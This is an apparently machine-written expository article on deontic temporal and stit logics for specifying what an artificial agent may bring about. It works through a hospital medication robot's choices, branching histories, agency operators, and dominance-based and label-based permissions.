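# Deontic temporal logic for AI permissions: specifying what an artificial agent may bring about

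## Why permission needs a logic of agency and time

Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, and temporal logic deals with statements whose truth changes over time. Deontic temporal logics combine the two, so a single formula can express a rule such as "after a missed dose, the robot may not give a double dose the next morning". The versions that matter most for artificial agents also contain an operator for agency, because a rule for a machine normally concerns what the machine itself brings about, rather than what other people or chance bring about.

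To check the control program of a hospital robot that hands out medication against the sentence "the robot may give the evening dose", we need to know what would make that sentence true. Perhaps it is enough that no rule forbids the dose, or perhaps the robot must also be able to guarantee that the patient receives it. The sentence can also be true at six o'clock and false at seven, if a nurse has given the dose by hand in between. Ordinary logic has no means of distinguishing these points, but modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", supplies most of what is needed.

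### Truth at a world

In modal logic, a sentence is true or false at a possible world, which is one complete way things could be. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that links each world to the worlds that are possible relative to it (its accessible worlds), and a record of which basic sentences are true at which worlds. The sentence □p ("necessarily p") is true at a world when p is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇p ("possibly p") is true when p is true at one or more of them. The two operators are duals, so "possibly p" is equivalent to "not necessarily not p", or ◇p = ¬□¬p.

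Which principles hold depends on the accessibility relation between worlds. If every world is accessible from itself, then □p → p holds everywhere, meaning that whatever is necessary is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls this truth-implying kind of necessity "alethic". Obligation differs from it in not satisfying □p → p, since what is obligatory may not be done.

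### Next, always, eventually, until

In the 1950s the logician Arthur Prior turned the same machinery on time. The worlds became instants and "accessible" became "later", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) recounts. Specifications for machines mostly use four operators:

- Xp, "next p": p is true at the next instant.
- Gp, "always p": p is true now and at every later instant.
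- Fp, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later instant.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later instant, and p is true at every instant before that, starting from now.

Teaching slides from TU Graz (2023) illustrate the first three with an arbiter, a circuit that grants users access to a shared resource. Let r be "there is a request" and g "the arbiter gives a grant". The formula G(r → Xg) requires a grant one step after every request, G(r → (Xg ∨ XXg)) requires it within two steps, and G(r → Fg) requires only that it comes eventually. A finite log can show a breach of the first two formulas but not of the third, since the grant may still come later. If a ward's rule were "the robot eventually answers every call", a call left unanswered for a week would not breach it.

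Hans Kamp introduced "until" in his 1968 dissertation. The operator requires its second condition to come true eventually, so "The drawer stays locked until a nurse approves", written as *locked* U *approved*, is false if no nurse ever approves, even if the drawer stays locked forever. To require the lock without requiring approval, one has to write (*locked* U *approved*) ∨ G *locked*. Philosophers usually read these operators strictly, as covering only later instants, while computer scientists include the present, as the list above does. The difference matters because "next" can be defined with Kamp's strict "until" but not with the computer scientists' version.

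Amir Pnueli applied these operators to programs in 1977. A formula in his linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run of a program, which is an endless sequence of states. LTL works well for asking whether a program ever reaches a bad state, but less well for permission, because a run includes only what the agent did, not what it could have done instead.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic as an active field dates from a paper Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* stresses that his operators applied to types of act, such as attending or stealing, and not to whole sentences. He took permission as the one undefined notion. According to *The Logic of Morality* (2000), he defined a forbidden act as one that is not permitted, and then defined obligation in terms of the forbidden.

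His successors rearranged this into what is now called standard deontic logic, or SDL. It applies to sentences and takes obligation as its basic notion, with Op meaning "it is obligatory that p". Its models have acceptable worlds in place of accessible ones. A world is acceptable from the standpoint of a given world if everything obligatory in the given world is the case in it. The other notions are defined in terms of obligation.

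| Status of p | Definition | What the acceptable worlds look like |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Op | p holds in all of them |
| Permitted | ¬O¬p | p holds in at least one |
| Forbidden | O¬p | p holds in none |
| Omissible | ¬Op | p fails in at least one |
| Optional | ¬Op ∧ ¬O¬p | p holds in some and fails in others |

Permission is the dual of obligation, just as possibility is the dual of necessity, and something is prohibited when its negation is obligatory. SDL adds three principles to propositional logic. First, if an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent (O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)). Second, obligations do not conflict (Op → ¬O¬p). Third, every logical truth is obligatory, a principle few people defend for its own sake but which keeps the mathematics simple. The second principle corresponds to the condition that every world in the model has at least one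 acceptable world. If a world had none, p and ¬p would both hold vacuously in all its acceptable worlds, and the robot would be obliged both to give the dose and to withhold it.

In standard deontic logic (SDL), every proposition p is obligatory, optional or forbidden, so whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If a hospital has never considered whether its robot may photograph a wound, SDL cannot express that the matter is undecided. Von Wright raised this difficulty in 1968. One remedy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is to add an operator for "according to the rulebook", since a rulebook can lack a permission without containing a prohibition.

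The other feature concerns how to read O in English. The counterpart of "may" seems to be "must", although most authors read O as "ought". "You can skip the meeting, though you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but if O means "ought", the sentence becomes ¬Op ∧ Op in SDL, a contradiction. Formulas with O therefore fit hard requirements on a machine better than they fit recommendations, even in papers that read O as "ought".

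### Why "necessarily" cannot stand for "ought"

O closely resembles □, but engineers can't simply replace it with □ to reuse their tools for temporal and modal logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), a paper on the obligations of self-driving cars, shows why. Suppose □ *change-lane* means "the car ought to change lanes". Alethic logic contains □p → p, which would then mean that if the car ought to change lanes, it does, so every duty would be fulfilled. The companion principle p → ◇p would mean that whatever happens is permitted, so a robot that gave a double dose would have been permitted to give it.

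Rules about what should happen after a breach are among the most useful a machine can have, but reading □ as "ought" also makes all of them empty. On this reading, "the robot ought to give the dose, and it does not" is a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. "In that case it must alert the nurse" would be true, but so would "in that case it must delete the record".

SDL avoids the collapse by dropping one condition: a world need not be acceptable from its own standpoint. The world in which the robot skips the dose can lie outside the set of acceptable worlds, and the obligation stays true there, violated. (SDL still handles the follow-up duties badly. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that its formulas for such duties come out either inconsistent or redundant.)

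The argument counts against simply replacing O with □, but not against every attempt to define obligation in terms of necessity. Alan Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found one that works formally. The construction adds a constant d, meaning "all normative demands are met", assumes that d is possible, and defines Op as □(d → p), so p is obligatory when meeting all demands requires it. Every theorem of SDL follows. It is more doubtful that this explains obligation, because d already contains the idea of a demand. But it does show that getting obligation from necessity requires adding a standard that actual events can fail to meet.

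### Four sentences about a car

Obligation is one of four notions that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish in rules for machines, illustrating each with a sentence about the same manoeuvre.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish four statements about a car. "The car *will* eventually change lanes" expresses necessity, and it could be true even if the car merely hit a slippery patch and slid across. "The car *can* change lanes" expresses an ability, which the car may never use. "The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes" expresses agency, since the car ensures the change. "The car *ought to* change lanes" expresses an obligation, which the car may fail to meet, by choice or because it is unable to. No two of these statements are equivalent, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want a logic with a separate operator for each notion, so that nobody has to invent a new basic sentence for every case.

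Their label for the first sentence is slightly imprecise. If several futures are open, the car may change lanes in some and not in others, and the change is necessary in any strong sense only if it occurs in all of them. Logicians of branching time reserve the word "settled" for that case. The second sentence is ambiguous in English, because "the car can change lanes" may mean that the car is able to or that it has permission. A car may be able to cross a solid line without being allowed to, or have permission to merge but no gap to merge into.

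SDL can express at most the fourth sentence, and only as "it ought to be that the lane change occurs", which leaves out the car. Adding an operator for agency fixes this. The formula [r stit: p] means "the robot sees to it that p", where "stit" abbreviates "sees to it that". The encyclopedia's entry on deontic logic works through the combinations using someone lighting a candle. They apply directly to a robot and a medicine cabinet, where p is "the cabinet is open".

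- O¬[r stit: p]: the robot must not open the cabinet. A nurse still may.
- O[r stit: ¬p]: the robot must see to it that the cabinet is not open. This is stronger, and obliges the robot to keep the nurse out as well.
- ¬O¬[r stit: p]: the robot may open the cabinet.
- ¬O[r stit: p]: the robot may refrain from opening it.

Without the agency operator, the first two both become O¬p, "the cabinet ought not to be open", and a robot built to satisfy that formula might lock out the staff. A specification of permissions has the same problem, since "it is permitted that the cabinet is open" leaves out who may open it.

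### Where the framework came from

The parts of this logic were developed over some forty years, most of them by people who were not thinking about machines. In September 1958 Saul Kripke wrote to Prior, proposing to represent time as a tree, with one past behind each point and several possible futures ahead of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Prior developed the idea through the 1960s with an interest in free will and the status of statements about the future. In one of his versions, a sentence about the future has a truth value only relative to a moment (a point in the tree) and a history (one complete path through it). "The patient will sleep tonight" can then be true at this moment on one history and false at the same moment on another. Richmond Thomason added in 1970 that a sentence is true outright at a moment if it is true on every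 history through that moment, false outright if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

A tree of this kind contains open possibilities but no agents. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff added agents in 1988, in an article on "seeing to it that", which they treated as an operator in its own right instead of trying to reduce it to necessity. On their account, an agent who acts rules out some of the histories that were open a moment before, and sees to whatever holds on all the histories that remain. John Horty and Belnap followed in 1995 with the deliberative version, which also requires that the result was not already settled, so no agent can see to it that the sun rises.

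Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) applied this theory of action to obligation. In a review of the book, Bartha (2002) described a field in "moderate crisis", in which nearly every deontic logician had a new system. Peter Geach and others had also complained that the field's results had little to do with the obligations of actual agents. Horty responded by separating what ought to be the case from what a particular agent ought to do, and by basing the second on a comparison of the choices open to the agent.

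Researchers began to apply this logic to robots in 2005. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose it for cars because it has operators for all four of their notions and includes a temporal logic. They also chose it because its branching futures can represent surroundings outside a controller's control, and because it derives obligations from the value of outcomes, a quantity that many controllers already maximise.

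### The order of the work

Anyone writing or judging permissions for the medication robot faces the remaining questions in a fairly fixed order. They first need a model that specifies the moments, the histories, and the choices the robot has at each moment. They can sort those choices into permitted and not permitted only once they have the model, and they need a standard for comparing the choices because the robot rarely controls everything that follows from what it does. Even after the choices are sorted, "the robot may bring about p" could mean that at least one permitted choice leads to p, or that every choice that leads to p is permitted.

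Permissions also lapse and arise, so the next task is to track them from moment to moment. Further difficulties arise when a robot does not know whether a nurse has already given the dose, or when the results of its actions depend on what the nurse does next. An engineer then writes the rules of the ward as formulas and runs an algorithm that decides whether a given control program satisfies them. If it does not, the engineer looks for a policy that does, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state the robot may be in.

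## Building the model of moments, histories and choices

A stit model combines a tree of moments, which represents how events may unfold, with a function that gives each agent a set of choices at each moment. The modeller specifies both before any rule applies, and small decisions at this stage change what the robot counts as doing.

### The tree

The tree is a non-empty set of moments with an ordering <, where m < m′ means that m comes before m′. No moment comes before itself, and if m comes before m′ and m′ before m″, then m comes before m″. The ordering must also be linear towards the past, meaning that if two different moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, points out that this condition restricts only predecessors. Two moments can share a predecessor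 without either coming before the other, for example when a nurse has entered the room by seven o'clock on one branch and nobody has on another.

A history, or complete path, is a set of moments in which any two are ordered by <, and to which no other moment can be added without breaking that order. H_m is the set of all histories that pass through the moment m. This set can shrink but never grows as time passes, because every history through a later moment also passes through the earlier ones, while some histories through an earlier moment may branch off before the later one.

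As in Prior's account, formulas are true or false at an index m/h, a moment paired with a history through it. "The medicine is in the drawer" concerns only the present, so at a given moment it has the same truth value on every history. The operator □ now means "settled", so □A is true at m/h when A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in H_m. ◇A is true at m/h when A is true at m/h′ for at least one such h′. Temporal operators keep the history fixed and change the moment. For example, XA is true at m/h when A is true at m′/h, where m′ is the next moment on h.

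Logicians and engineers differ over how to interpret basic sentences. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007), Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard assign each basic sentence a set of indices, so a claim about the rest of the day can itself be a basic sentence. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assign basic sentences to moments alone, as is common when verifying control systems, and acknowledge that this is less general. They need a temporal operator to make a claim about the rest of the day, such as "eventually the patient takes the dose". The robot model below uses indices, which keeps its formulas short.

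### The robot at the bedside

At six o'clock, the moment m, the medication robot is at a patient's bed with the evening dose. It can hand the medicine over (K1), call a nurse (K2) or leave the medicine on a table (K3). At the same moment, the patient either cooperates (S1) or refuses (S2). Each of the six combinations is consistent with exactly one history. D stands for "the dose is taken today".

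| | S1: the patient cooperates | S2: the patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| K1: hand over the medicine | h1: D is true | h2: D is false |
| K2: call a nurse | h3: D is true | h4: D is true |
| K3: leave it on the table | h5: D is true | h6: D is false |

On h4 the patient refuses at first and takes the dose an hour later, after the nurse explains what it is for. On h6 the medicine is still on the table at midnight.

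An agent's choices at m form a partition of H_m: no choice is empty, and every history through m belongs to exactly one choice. The robot's choices are the rows of the table: K1 = {h1, h2}, K2 = {h3, h4} and K3 = {h5, h6}. The patient's are the columns: S1 = {h1, h3, h5} and S2 = {h2, h4, h6}. By acting, an agent selects one of its sets, but not a single history within it. By choosing K1, the robot can narrow the evening down to h1 or h2, and the patient's choice decides between them. The logic represents an action only by the histories it leaves open and does not use labels such as "hand over".

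### Two constraints on choices

Two histories are undivided at m if they share a moment later than m. The first constraint, "no choice between undivided histories", requires that such histories belong to the same choice at m for every agent. If two evenings are identical until seven o'clock and then diverge, nobody can choose between them at six, including the agent whose act will divide them. At six the robot can plan what to do at seven, but it can't yet make that choice.

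The robot model satisfies this constraint if each of the six histories has its own next moment after m, because then no two of them are undivided at m. The model violates the constraint if the robot first hands over the medicine and the patient decides only afterwards whether to swallow it. In that case h1 and h2 share a later moment, when the patient is holding the medicine, so they are undivided at six o'clock. The constraint then requires them to belong to the same choice of the patient, but S1 contains one and S2 the other. To fix this, the modeller has to move the patient's decision to the later moment and give the patient a single choice at six, the whole of H_m, while the robot's three choices stay the same.

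Balbiani and colleagues leave this constraint out of their definition of a model. Their language has no temporal operators, so no formula in it could reveal the difference.

The second constraint, independence of agents, applies to agents who choose at the same moment. Any combination of their choices, one from each agent, must have at least one history in common. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, explain this as the principle that other agents' choices can never deprive an agent of its own. The robot model has 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, and each contains one history, from K1 ∩ S1 = {h1} to K3 ∩ S2 = {h6}. A modeller who believes that this patient never takes medicine from a table should keep h5 and make D false on it. Deleting h5 would violate the constraint, because K3 and S1 would then have no history in common.

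Belnap called independence both "fierce" and "banal". It seems banal because agents who act at the same moment have had no time to interfere with each other. One of Khaitovich's axioms shows how fierce it is. If each agent is able to see to some result, all of these results are possible together. So if the robot is able at six to keep the medicine cabinet shut, the nurse is not able at six to see to it that the cabinet is open. A specification that gives the robot the power to keep the cabinet shut and the nurse the power to open it, both at the same moment, has no model.

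The most obvious objection to independence comes from shared resources. Two robots arrive at a lift with room for one. Each can enter, it seems, but they can't both enter, so the two choices have no history in common. One reply is to describe the choices more carefully, using a reading that Grossi and colleagues mention, on which an agent's choices are the actions it can *try*. Both robots can try to enter, and the history on which both try may be one on which they collide in the doorway. This restores independence. It also means that neither robot can see to it that it enters, since the other may be trying too, but that seems acceptable. If one robot arrives first, the modeller can put the choices at successive moments.

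Neither remedy lets a modeller describe two agents as independent in some respects but not in others. Grossi and colleagues list this as future work, with independence restricted to a chosen set of basic sentences. Not every logic of agency includes the independence constraint. Balbiani and colleagues note that Brian Chellas, after whom the simplest stit operator is named, worked without it.

Independence also concerns only which combinations of choices are possible. It does not determine whether the patient who refused the robot on h2 would have refused if the robot had called a nurse instead. That question arises as soon as we compare the robot's choices.

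### What an agent sees to

We can define three operators for agency, each in terms of the choice of agent i that contains the history h.

- [i cstit: A] is true at m/h when A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in that choice.
- [i dstit: A] is true at m/h when [i cstit: A] is true there and A is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ in H_m.
- [i xstit: A] is true at m/h when, on every history h′ in that choice, A is true at the next moment after m.

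The "c" stands for Chellas, the "d" for "deliberative" and the "x" for "next". At m/h1 the dose is taken, so D is true. But the robot does not see to it that the dose is taken, because its choice there, K1, also contains h2, where D is false. The robot handed over the medicine and the patient happened to cooperate. At m/h3 the robot's choice is K2, which contains h3 and h4. D is true on both, so the robot sees to it that the dose is taken. It also does so deliberately, in the sense of dstit, because D is false on h2 and so was not settled.

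The same calculation applies to the patient. S1 contains h1, h3 and h5, and D is true on all of them, so a patient who cooperates sees to it that the dose is taken. On h3 both the robot and the patient see to it, each by a choice that would have been enough alone. This matters for tracing responsibility from these formulas, because "the robot saw to it" does not mean that nobody else did.

Both results depend on which histories the modeller has included. If the nurse is sometimes busy, K2 should include another history on which the patient refuses, no nurse comes and the dose is missed. K2 would then no longer ensure D, and the robot could not see to it that D by any choice. A modeller can add such a history because the joint choice of all agents may leave several histories open. In a worked example by Grossi and colleagues, one agent has three choices and the other has two, which gives six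 cells. The model has seven worlds because one combination of choices leaves two outcomes to chance.

Each of cstit and dstit can be defined from the other with the help of □, as Balbiani and colleagues show:

- [i dstit: A] ↔ [i cstit: A] ∧ ¬□A
- [i cstit: A] ↔ [i dstit: A] ∨ □A

Cstit is easier to calculate with. It obeys the laws of the modal logic S5, so whatever an agent sees to is true. But under cstit every agent sees to everything that is already settled, including the truths of arithmetic. Dstit excludes these cases, but an agent that deliberately sees to something no longer always deliberately sees to its logical consequences. Suppose it is settled that the lights in the ward are on. At m/h3 the robot deliberately sees to it that the dose is taken and the lights are on, because K2 ensures both and the combination was not settled. It does not deliberately see to it that the lights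 are on, because that was already settled. For this reason van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, take cstit as basic and treat dstit as an abbreviation.

Xstit is for effects that occur one step later. Let C be "a nurse has been called". At six o'clock C is still false, even on h3, so the robot cannot see to it in the sense of cstit, which requires C to be true already. At the next moment C is true on both h3 and h4, so [robot xstit: C] is true at m/h3. The operator assumes that every moment has a next one on each history, which suits a controller that runs in steps. A language with both cstit and X doesn't need a separate truth clause for xstit, since [i xstit: A] is equivalent to [i cstit: XA].

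Because of the first constraint on choices, anything an agent sees to in the xstit sense is settled at the next moment. All histories that pass through the next moment on h are undivided at m, so the constraint puts them in the same choice as h. If that choice ensures A for the next moment, A is true there on every history through that moment.

Independence has its own consequence for formulas in which one agent's action is the object of another's. Could the robot see to it that the patient sees to it that the dose is taken? Start from h1. The robot's row contains h1 and h2, and the patient's columns through these two histories cover all six cells of the table. So the robot sees to it that the patient sees to D only if D is true in every cell, and then D is settled. Balbiani and colleagues turn this into an equivalence for any two different agents:

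[i cstit: [j cstit: A]] ↔ □A

No agent can deliberately see to it that another agent deliberately does something at the same moment. This fits the idea that choices are free, but it means there is no direct way to write "the robot makes the patient swallow the tablet". Pressure and commands have to appear in the tree as earlier acts that leave the patient with fewer or worse choices later.

### Ability and refraining

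"The car can change lanes", one of the four sentences about a car, stated an ability. Stit logic writes this as ◇[i cstit: A], "possibly, the agent sees to it that A", which is true when at least one of the agent's choices at m ensures A. Since ◇ ranges over all histories through m, the formula is true at every index of the moment or at none. At m/h1 the robot does not see to it that the dose is taken, but it is able to, because K2 is also available at m.

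Khaitovich calls this causal ability because it does not depend on whether the agent wants the result or is aware of being able to bring it about. A robot with a working call button has the causal ability to call a nurse even if its software wrongly lists the button as broken. An agent may also be able to bring about each of two results without being able to bring about both together. The robot is able to see to it that it calls a nurse, and able to see to it that it leaves the medicine on the table, but no single choice does both.

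Van Berkel and Lyon place ability between weaker and stronger readings of "can". The weakest is plain possibility, ◇A, which involves no agent. A lunar eclipse, for example, may be possible without anyone being able to bring it about. The strongest is control, where the agent is able to see to A and also able to see to ¬A. The robot is able to get the dose taken but lacks control over it. K1 and K3 each leave one history on which the patient takes the dose and K2 leaves two, so no choice ensures that the dose is missed. The patient is in the same position, because refusing does not prevent the nurse from succeeding later. If a prohibition on bringing about a missed dose is read with cstit, neither of them could violate it at this moment.

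Refraining requires more than not doing something. A robot that is switched off in another building does not see to it that this patient takes the dose, but nobody would say that it refrains. Stit logic treats refraining as an act in its own right, "an embedding of a non-acting within an acting" in a phrase that van Berkel and Lyon quote. An agent refrains from seeing to A when it sees to it that it does not see to A:

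[i dstit: ¬[i dstit: A]]

This formula for refraining simplifies to ¬d ∧ ◇d, where d stands for [i dstit: A]. It means that the agent does not deliberately see to A, although it could have. Whether d is true depends only on the agent's choice and on what is settled at the moment, so d has the same truth value on all histories within one choice. If d is false, the agent's choice therefore guarantees ¬d, as dstit requires. The other condition of dstit is that ¬d was not settled, which means that d is true on some history through m. The switched-off robot does not meet this condition, so it does not refrain.

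It follows that refraining from refraining is the same as doing. If r stands for ¬d ∧ ◇d, then by the same reasoning, refraining from refraining is equivalent to ¬r ∧ ◇r.

1. Suppose ¬r ∧ ◇r is true. Since r is possible, so is d, and ◇d is true throughout the moment. The only remaining way for r to be false is for d to be true. The agent sees to A.
2. Suppose d is true. Then r is false. By the second condition of dstit, A is false on some history through m, and the choice containing that history does not ensure A. On that history d is false while ◇d is still true, so r is true there and ◇r holds at the moment.

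The equivalence also holds with cstit, but trivially, because [i cstit: ¬[i cstit: A]] reduces to ¬[i cstit: A]. Refraining is then the same as not doing, so the switched-off robot counts as refraining from nearly everything. Rules that require an agent to refrain, such as traffic rules, need the deliberative version.

In the robot model, both agents are able to get the dose taken, so at every index each either sees to it or refrains from seeing to it.

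| History | Is the dose taken? | Robot | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | refrains | sees to it |
| h2 | no | refrains | refrains |
| h3 | yes | sees to it | sees to it |
| h4 | yes | sees to it | refrains |
| h5 | yes | refrains | sees to it |
| h6 | no | refrains | refrains |

On h1, the robot refrains from seeing to D, yet D is true. The robot counts as refraining even though it held out the medicine, because holding it out did not guarantee the dose and another available choice did.

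### Models without a tree

Most of these calculations did not use the order of moments. Khaitovich observes that in basic stit logic, which has □ and cstit but no temporal operators, the truth conditions do not use the relation <. A model for this logic can therefore omit the tree.

Van Berkel and Lyon instead use relational models, in which worlds replace indices. One relation, R□, groups the worlds into classes, and each class is a moment. For each agent, a further relation divides every moment into smaller classes, which are the agent's choices. All these are equivalence relations, so the classes of any one relation never overlap. Independence still requires that, within a moment, any combination of one choice per agent has at least one world in common. [i cstit: A] is true at a world when A is true at every world in the same choice of agent i, and □A is true at a world when A is true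 at every world in the same moment.

In the translated robot model, six worlds w1 to w6, all in one moment, replace h1 to h6. The robot's relation groups them as {w1, w2}, {w3, w4} and {w5, w6}, and the patient's as {w1, w3, w5} and {w2, w4, w6}. D is true at w1, w3, w4 and w5. Every result in the last table stays the same. Even R□ can be dropped here, because an equivalence from Balbiani and colleagues allows "settled" to be defined as "one agent sees to it that another sees to it" when there are two or more agents.

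The simpler models make it easier to check whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some model makes all of them true at once. Grossi and colleagues report that any formula about individual agents that has a model has one with at most 2^n worlds, where n is the length of the formula. Balbiani and colleagues prove that checking consistency is NP-complete for a single agent, as hard as in ordinary propositional logic. For several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases are far beyond what any computer can handle, but a short list of rules for one robot and one patient is not necessarily one of them.

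Khaitovich simplifies further by keeping only statements of ability and dropping those about what an agent actually does. Each agent then needs only a list of the sets of outcomes it can guarantee, and no formula in this reduced language can express whether an agent's choices overlap. Such a model is enough for asking what a robot could do on a ward, but not for judging what it did, because h1 and h3 then do not differ in any way that concerns the robot's agency.

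Relational models of this kind are not enough when a rule refers to more than one moment. The rule "After a missed dose, the robot may not give a double dose the next morning" connects an evening with a morning on the same history, but separate classes of worlds do not record which morning follows which evening. They also cannot express the constraint on undivided histories, because it depends on which moments come later. A modeller who needs such rules has to keep the tree or add a relation that links each world to its successor.

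## Deciding which choices are permitted

The robot model specifies what each choice can lead to, but not which choices the robot may make. Horty determines which are permitted by giving every history a value and permitting the choices that no other choice beats. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) marks some histories as ideal instead of assigning values. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) labels the permitted actions directly, without using histories.

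### Values and dominance

Suppose the ward gives a missed dose the value 0 and a dose taken from the robot's hand the value 10. A dose taken from the table is worth 8, because the medicine lay unattended for a while, and a dose that takes up a nurse's time is worth 6.

| | S1: the patient cooperates | S2: the patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| K1: hand over the medicine | h1: 10 | h2: 0 |
| K2: call a nurse | h3: 6 | h4: 6 |
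| K3: leave it on the table | h5: 8 | h6: 0 |

Horty compares choices state by state, where a state is a combination of the other agents' choices. The patient is the only other agent here, so the states are S1 and S2. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set out the comparison in four steps.

1. For sets of histories Z and Y, Z ≤ Y when no history in Z has a higher value than any history in Y.
2. For choices K and K′, K ≤ K′ when K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S in every state S.
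3. K′ dominates K when K ≤ K′ is true and K′ ≤ K is false.
4. A choice is optimal when no available choice dominates it.

The optimal choices are the permitted ones. An agent i ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[i cstit: A], when every optimal choice of i ensures A.

K1, handing over the medicine, dominates K3, leaving it on the table. If the patient cooperates, K1 leads to 10 and K3 to 8, and if the patient refuses, both lead to 0. K2 is incomparable with K1 and K3 because it is worse than either if the patient cooperates and better if the patient refuses. So K1 and K2 are permitted and K3 is not.

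The robot therefore ought to see to it that it does not leave the medicine on the table. It has no obligation to see to it that the dose is taken (D), because K1 is optimal and D is false on h2. Obligations of this kind have the same truth value on every history through the moment, so the first obligation also holds on h5, where the robot violates it. This is a violation even though the patient takes the dose on h5 and the evening is worth more than it would have been with a nurse.

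Small changes to the example can lift the ban on K3. If medicine left within reach is worth even a little to a patient who refuses at first, say 2 instead of 0 on h6, K1 no longer dominates K3 and all three choices become permitted. Unlikely accidents can have the same effect. If a cooperative patient occasionally drops the tablet when the robot hands it over, and this history is worth 5, then the histories in K1 ∩ S1 have values 10 and 5, while every history in K3 ∩ S1 has value 8. Since 8 is higher than 5, K3 ≤ K1 is false, and the robot is permitted to leave the medicine on the table, however rarely patients drop the tablet.

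Dominance uses only the order of the values, so replacing 10, 8, 6 and 0 with 100, 7, 2 and 1 would not change which choices are permitted. It also derives the permissions from the model, so nobody has to rewrite them by hand when a new choice or outcome appears. According to van Berkel's *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), Murakami proved in 2005 that the logic of Horty's ought has a complete set of axioms and is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid.

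### What ought to be and what the robot ought to do

An older and simpler method uses only the best histories. *Session 10* (2019), a page of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives the usual clause, in which OA ("it ought to be that A") is true at m/h when A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m that has the highest value. To say that an agent ought to do something, one puts an agency operator inside O, as in O[i cstit: A].

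In the robot model, h1 is the only best history. On h1 the robot sees to it that it hands over the medicine, because it hands over the medicine on every history in K1. So O[robot cstit: *hand-over*] is true, meaning it ought to be that the robot hands over the medicine. But ⊙[robot cstit: *hand-over*] is false, meaning the robot has no duty to hand over the medicine, because calling a nurse is also optimal.

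This has the same structure as Horty's gambling problem. In the original, which Bartha finds "completely convincing", someone can keep $5 or bet it, double or nothing, on a coin toss. The best history is the one on which the gambler wins and has $10, so it ought to be that the gambler gambles. Few people would say that anyone has a duty to gamble, and the result doesn't depend on the odds. In the Bochum version, losing has a value of −20 and not gambling has a value of 5, but the "duty" to gamble remains. Under dominance it disappears, because gambling is worse than keeping the money when the coin falls the wrong way.

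The formula O[i cstit: A] fails because it evaluates a choice by its best history, which the agent's choice alone cannot guarantee. It also gives odd results about the dose. D is true on h1, so it ought to be that the dose is taken. But the robot does not see to D on h1, so it ought to be that the robot does *not* see to it that the dose is taken, and an engineer who read this as an instruction would remove the call button.

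"It ought to be that A" is still useful for judging outcomes. In the Bochum notes' example, "Albert ought to win the medal" can mean that Albert deserves it without implying that he has the power to win. Ward staff can also judge that a patient ought to get a dose before anyone has decided whose job it is to give it. But such a sentence does not imply that the robot has a duty.

### Marking histories or actions directly

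The clause for OA needs a set of ideal histories, but the set doesn't have to come from values. Van Berkel and Lyon drop the values and add conditions that make the result a duty of an agent. Their models contain worlds instead of histories, but the conditions carry over. For each agent i and each moment m:

- every history that is ideal for i at m passes through m;
- the same histories are ideal from the standpoint of every history through m;
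- if a history is ideal, so is every other history in the same choice of i;
- at least one choice of i consists of ideal histories.

Agent i ought to see to it that A, written ⊗A, when A is true on every history that is ideal for i.

The third condition removes the gambling problem. A modeller can't mark h1 alone as ideal, because h2 belongs to the same choice. Only whole rows of the table can be ideal, and at least one must be, so three rows allow seven possible markings. To reproduce Horty's result, the modeller marks h1, h2, h3 and h4. "Ideal" here means that the robot's choice met the standard, not that the evening went well, since the patient misses the dose on h2.

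Shi's models are transition systems, in which agents act in a state and their actions lead to a next state. In each state, each agent has a non-empty set of available actions, and a non-empty subset of these is permitted. Nothing else in the model concerns norms. Shi gives each agent its own version of Anderson and Kanger's constant d, which is true at m/h when the agent's action there is permitted. For the robot, d is true on h1 to h4 and false on h5 and h6. The Anderson–Kanger definitions then apply:

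- A is obligatory: □(d → A)
- A is permitted: ◇(d ∧ A)

Shi later replaces the second with four kinds of permission. Because d has the same truth value throughout a choice, □(d → A) is equivalent to □(d → [robot cstit: A]). If A holds on every permitted history, it holds throughout every permitted choice, so each of those choices ensures A.

At a single moment, van Berkel and Lyon's marks and Shi's labels are equivalent, since both specify a non-empty set of permitted choices for each agent. Shi describes the approach as Horty's with the first two steps merged. The modeller enters the permitted actions directly instead of ranking outcomes and then testing for dominance. A modeller who has values for the outcomes can still run Horty's dominance test and enter the result as labels.

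Labels work well when the engineer is given a rule to apply. If the hospital's policy is that nobody leaves medicine unattended, K3 is forbidden, and the engineer doesn't need to invent a numerical value for h6 to get that answer. Van Berkel and Lyon give a more general reason to avoid values: moral problems are often hard to quantify. They also prove that exactly the same formulas are valid in models with labels as in models with values, so avoiding values doesn't change the logic.

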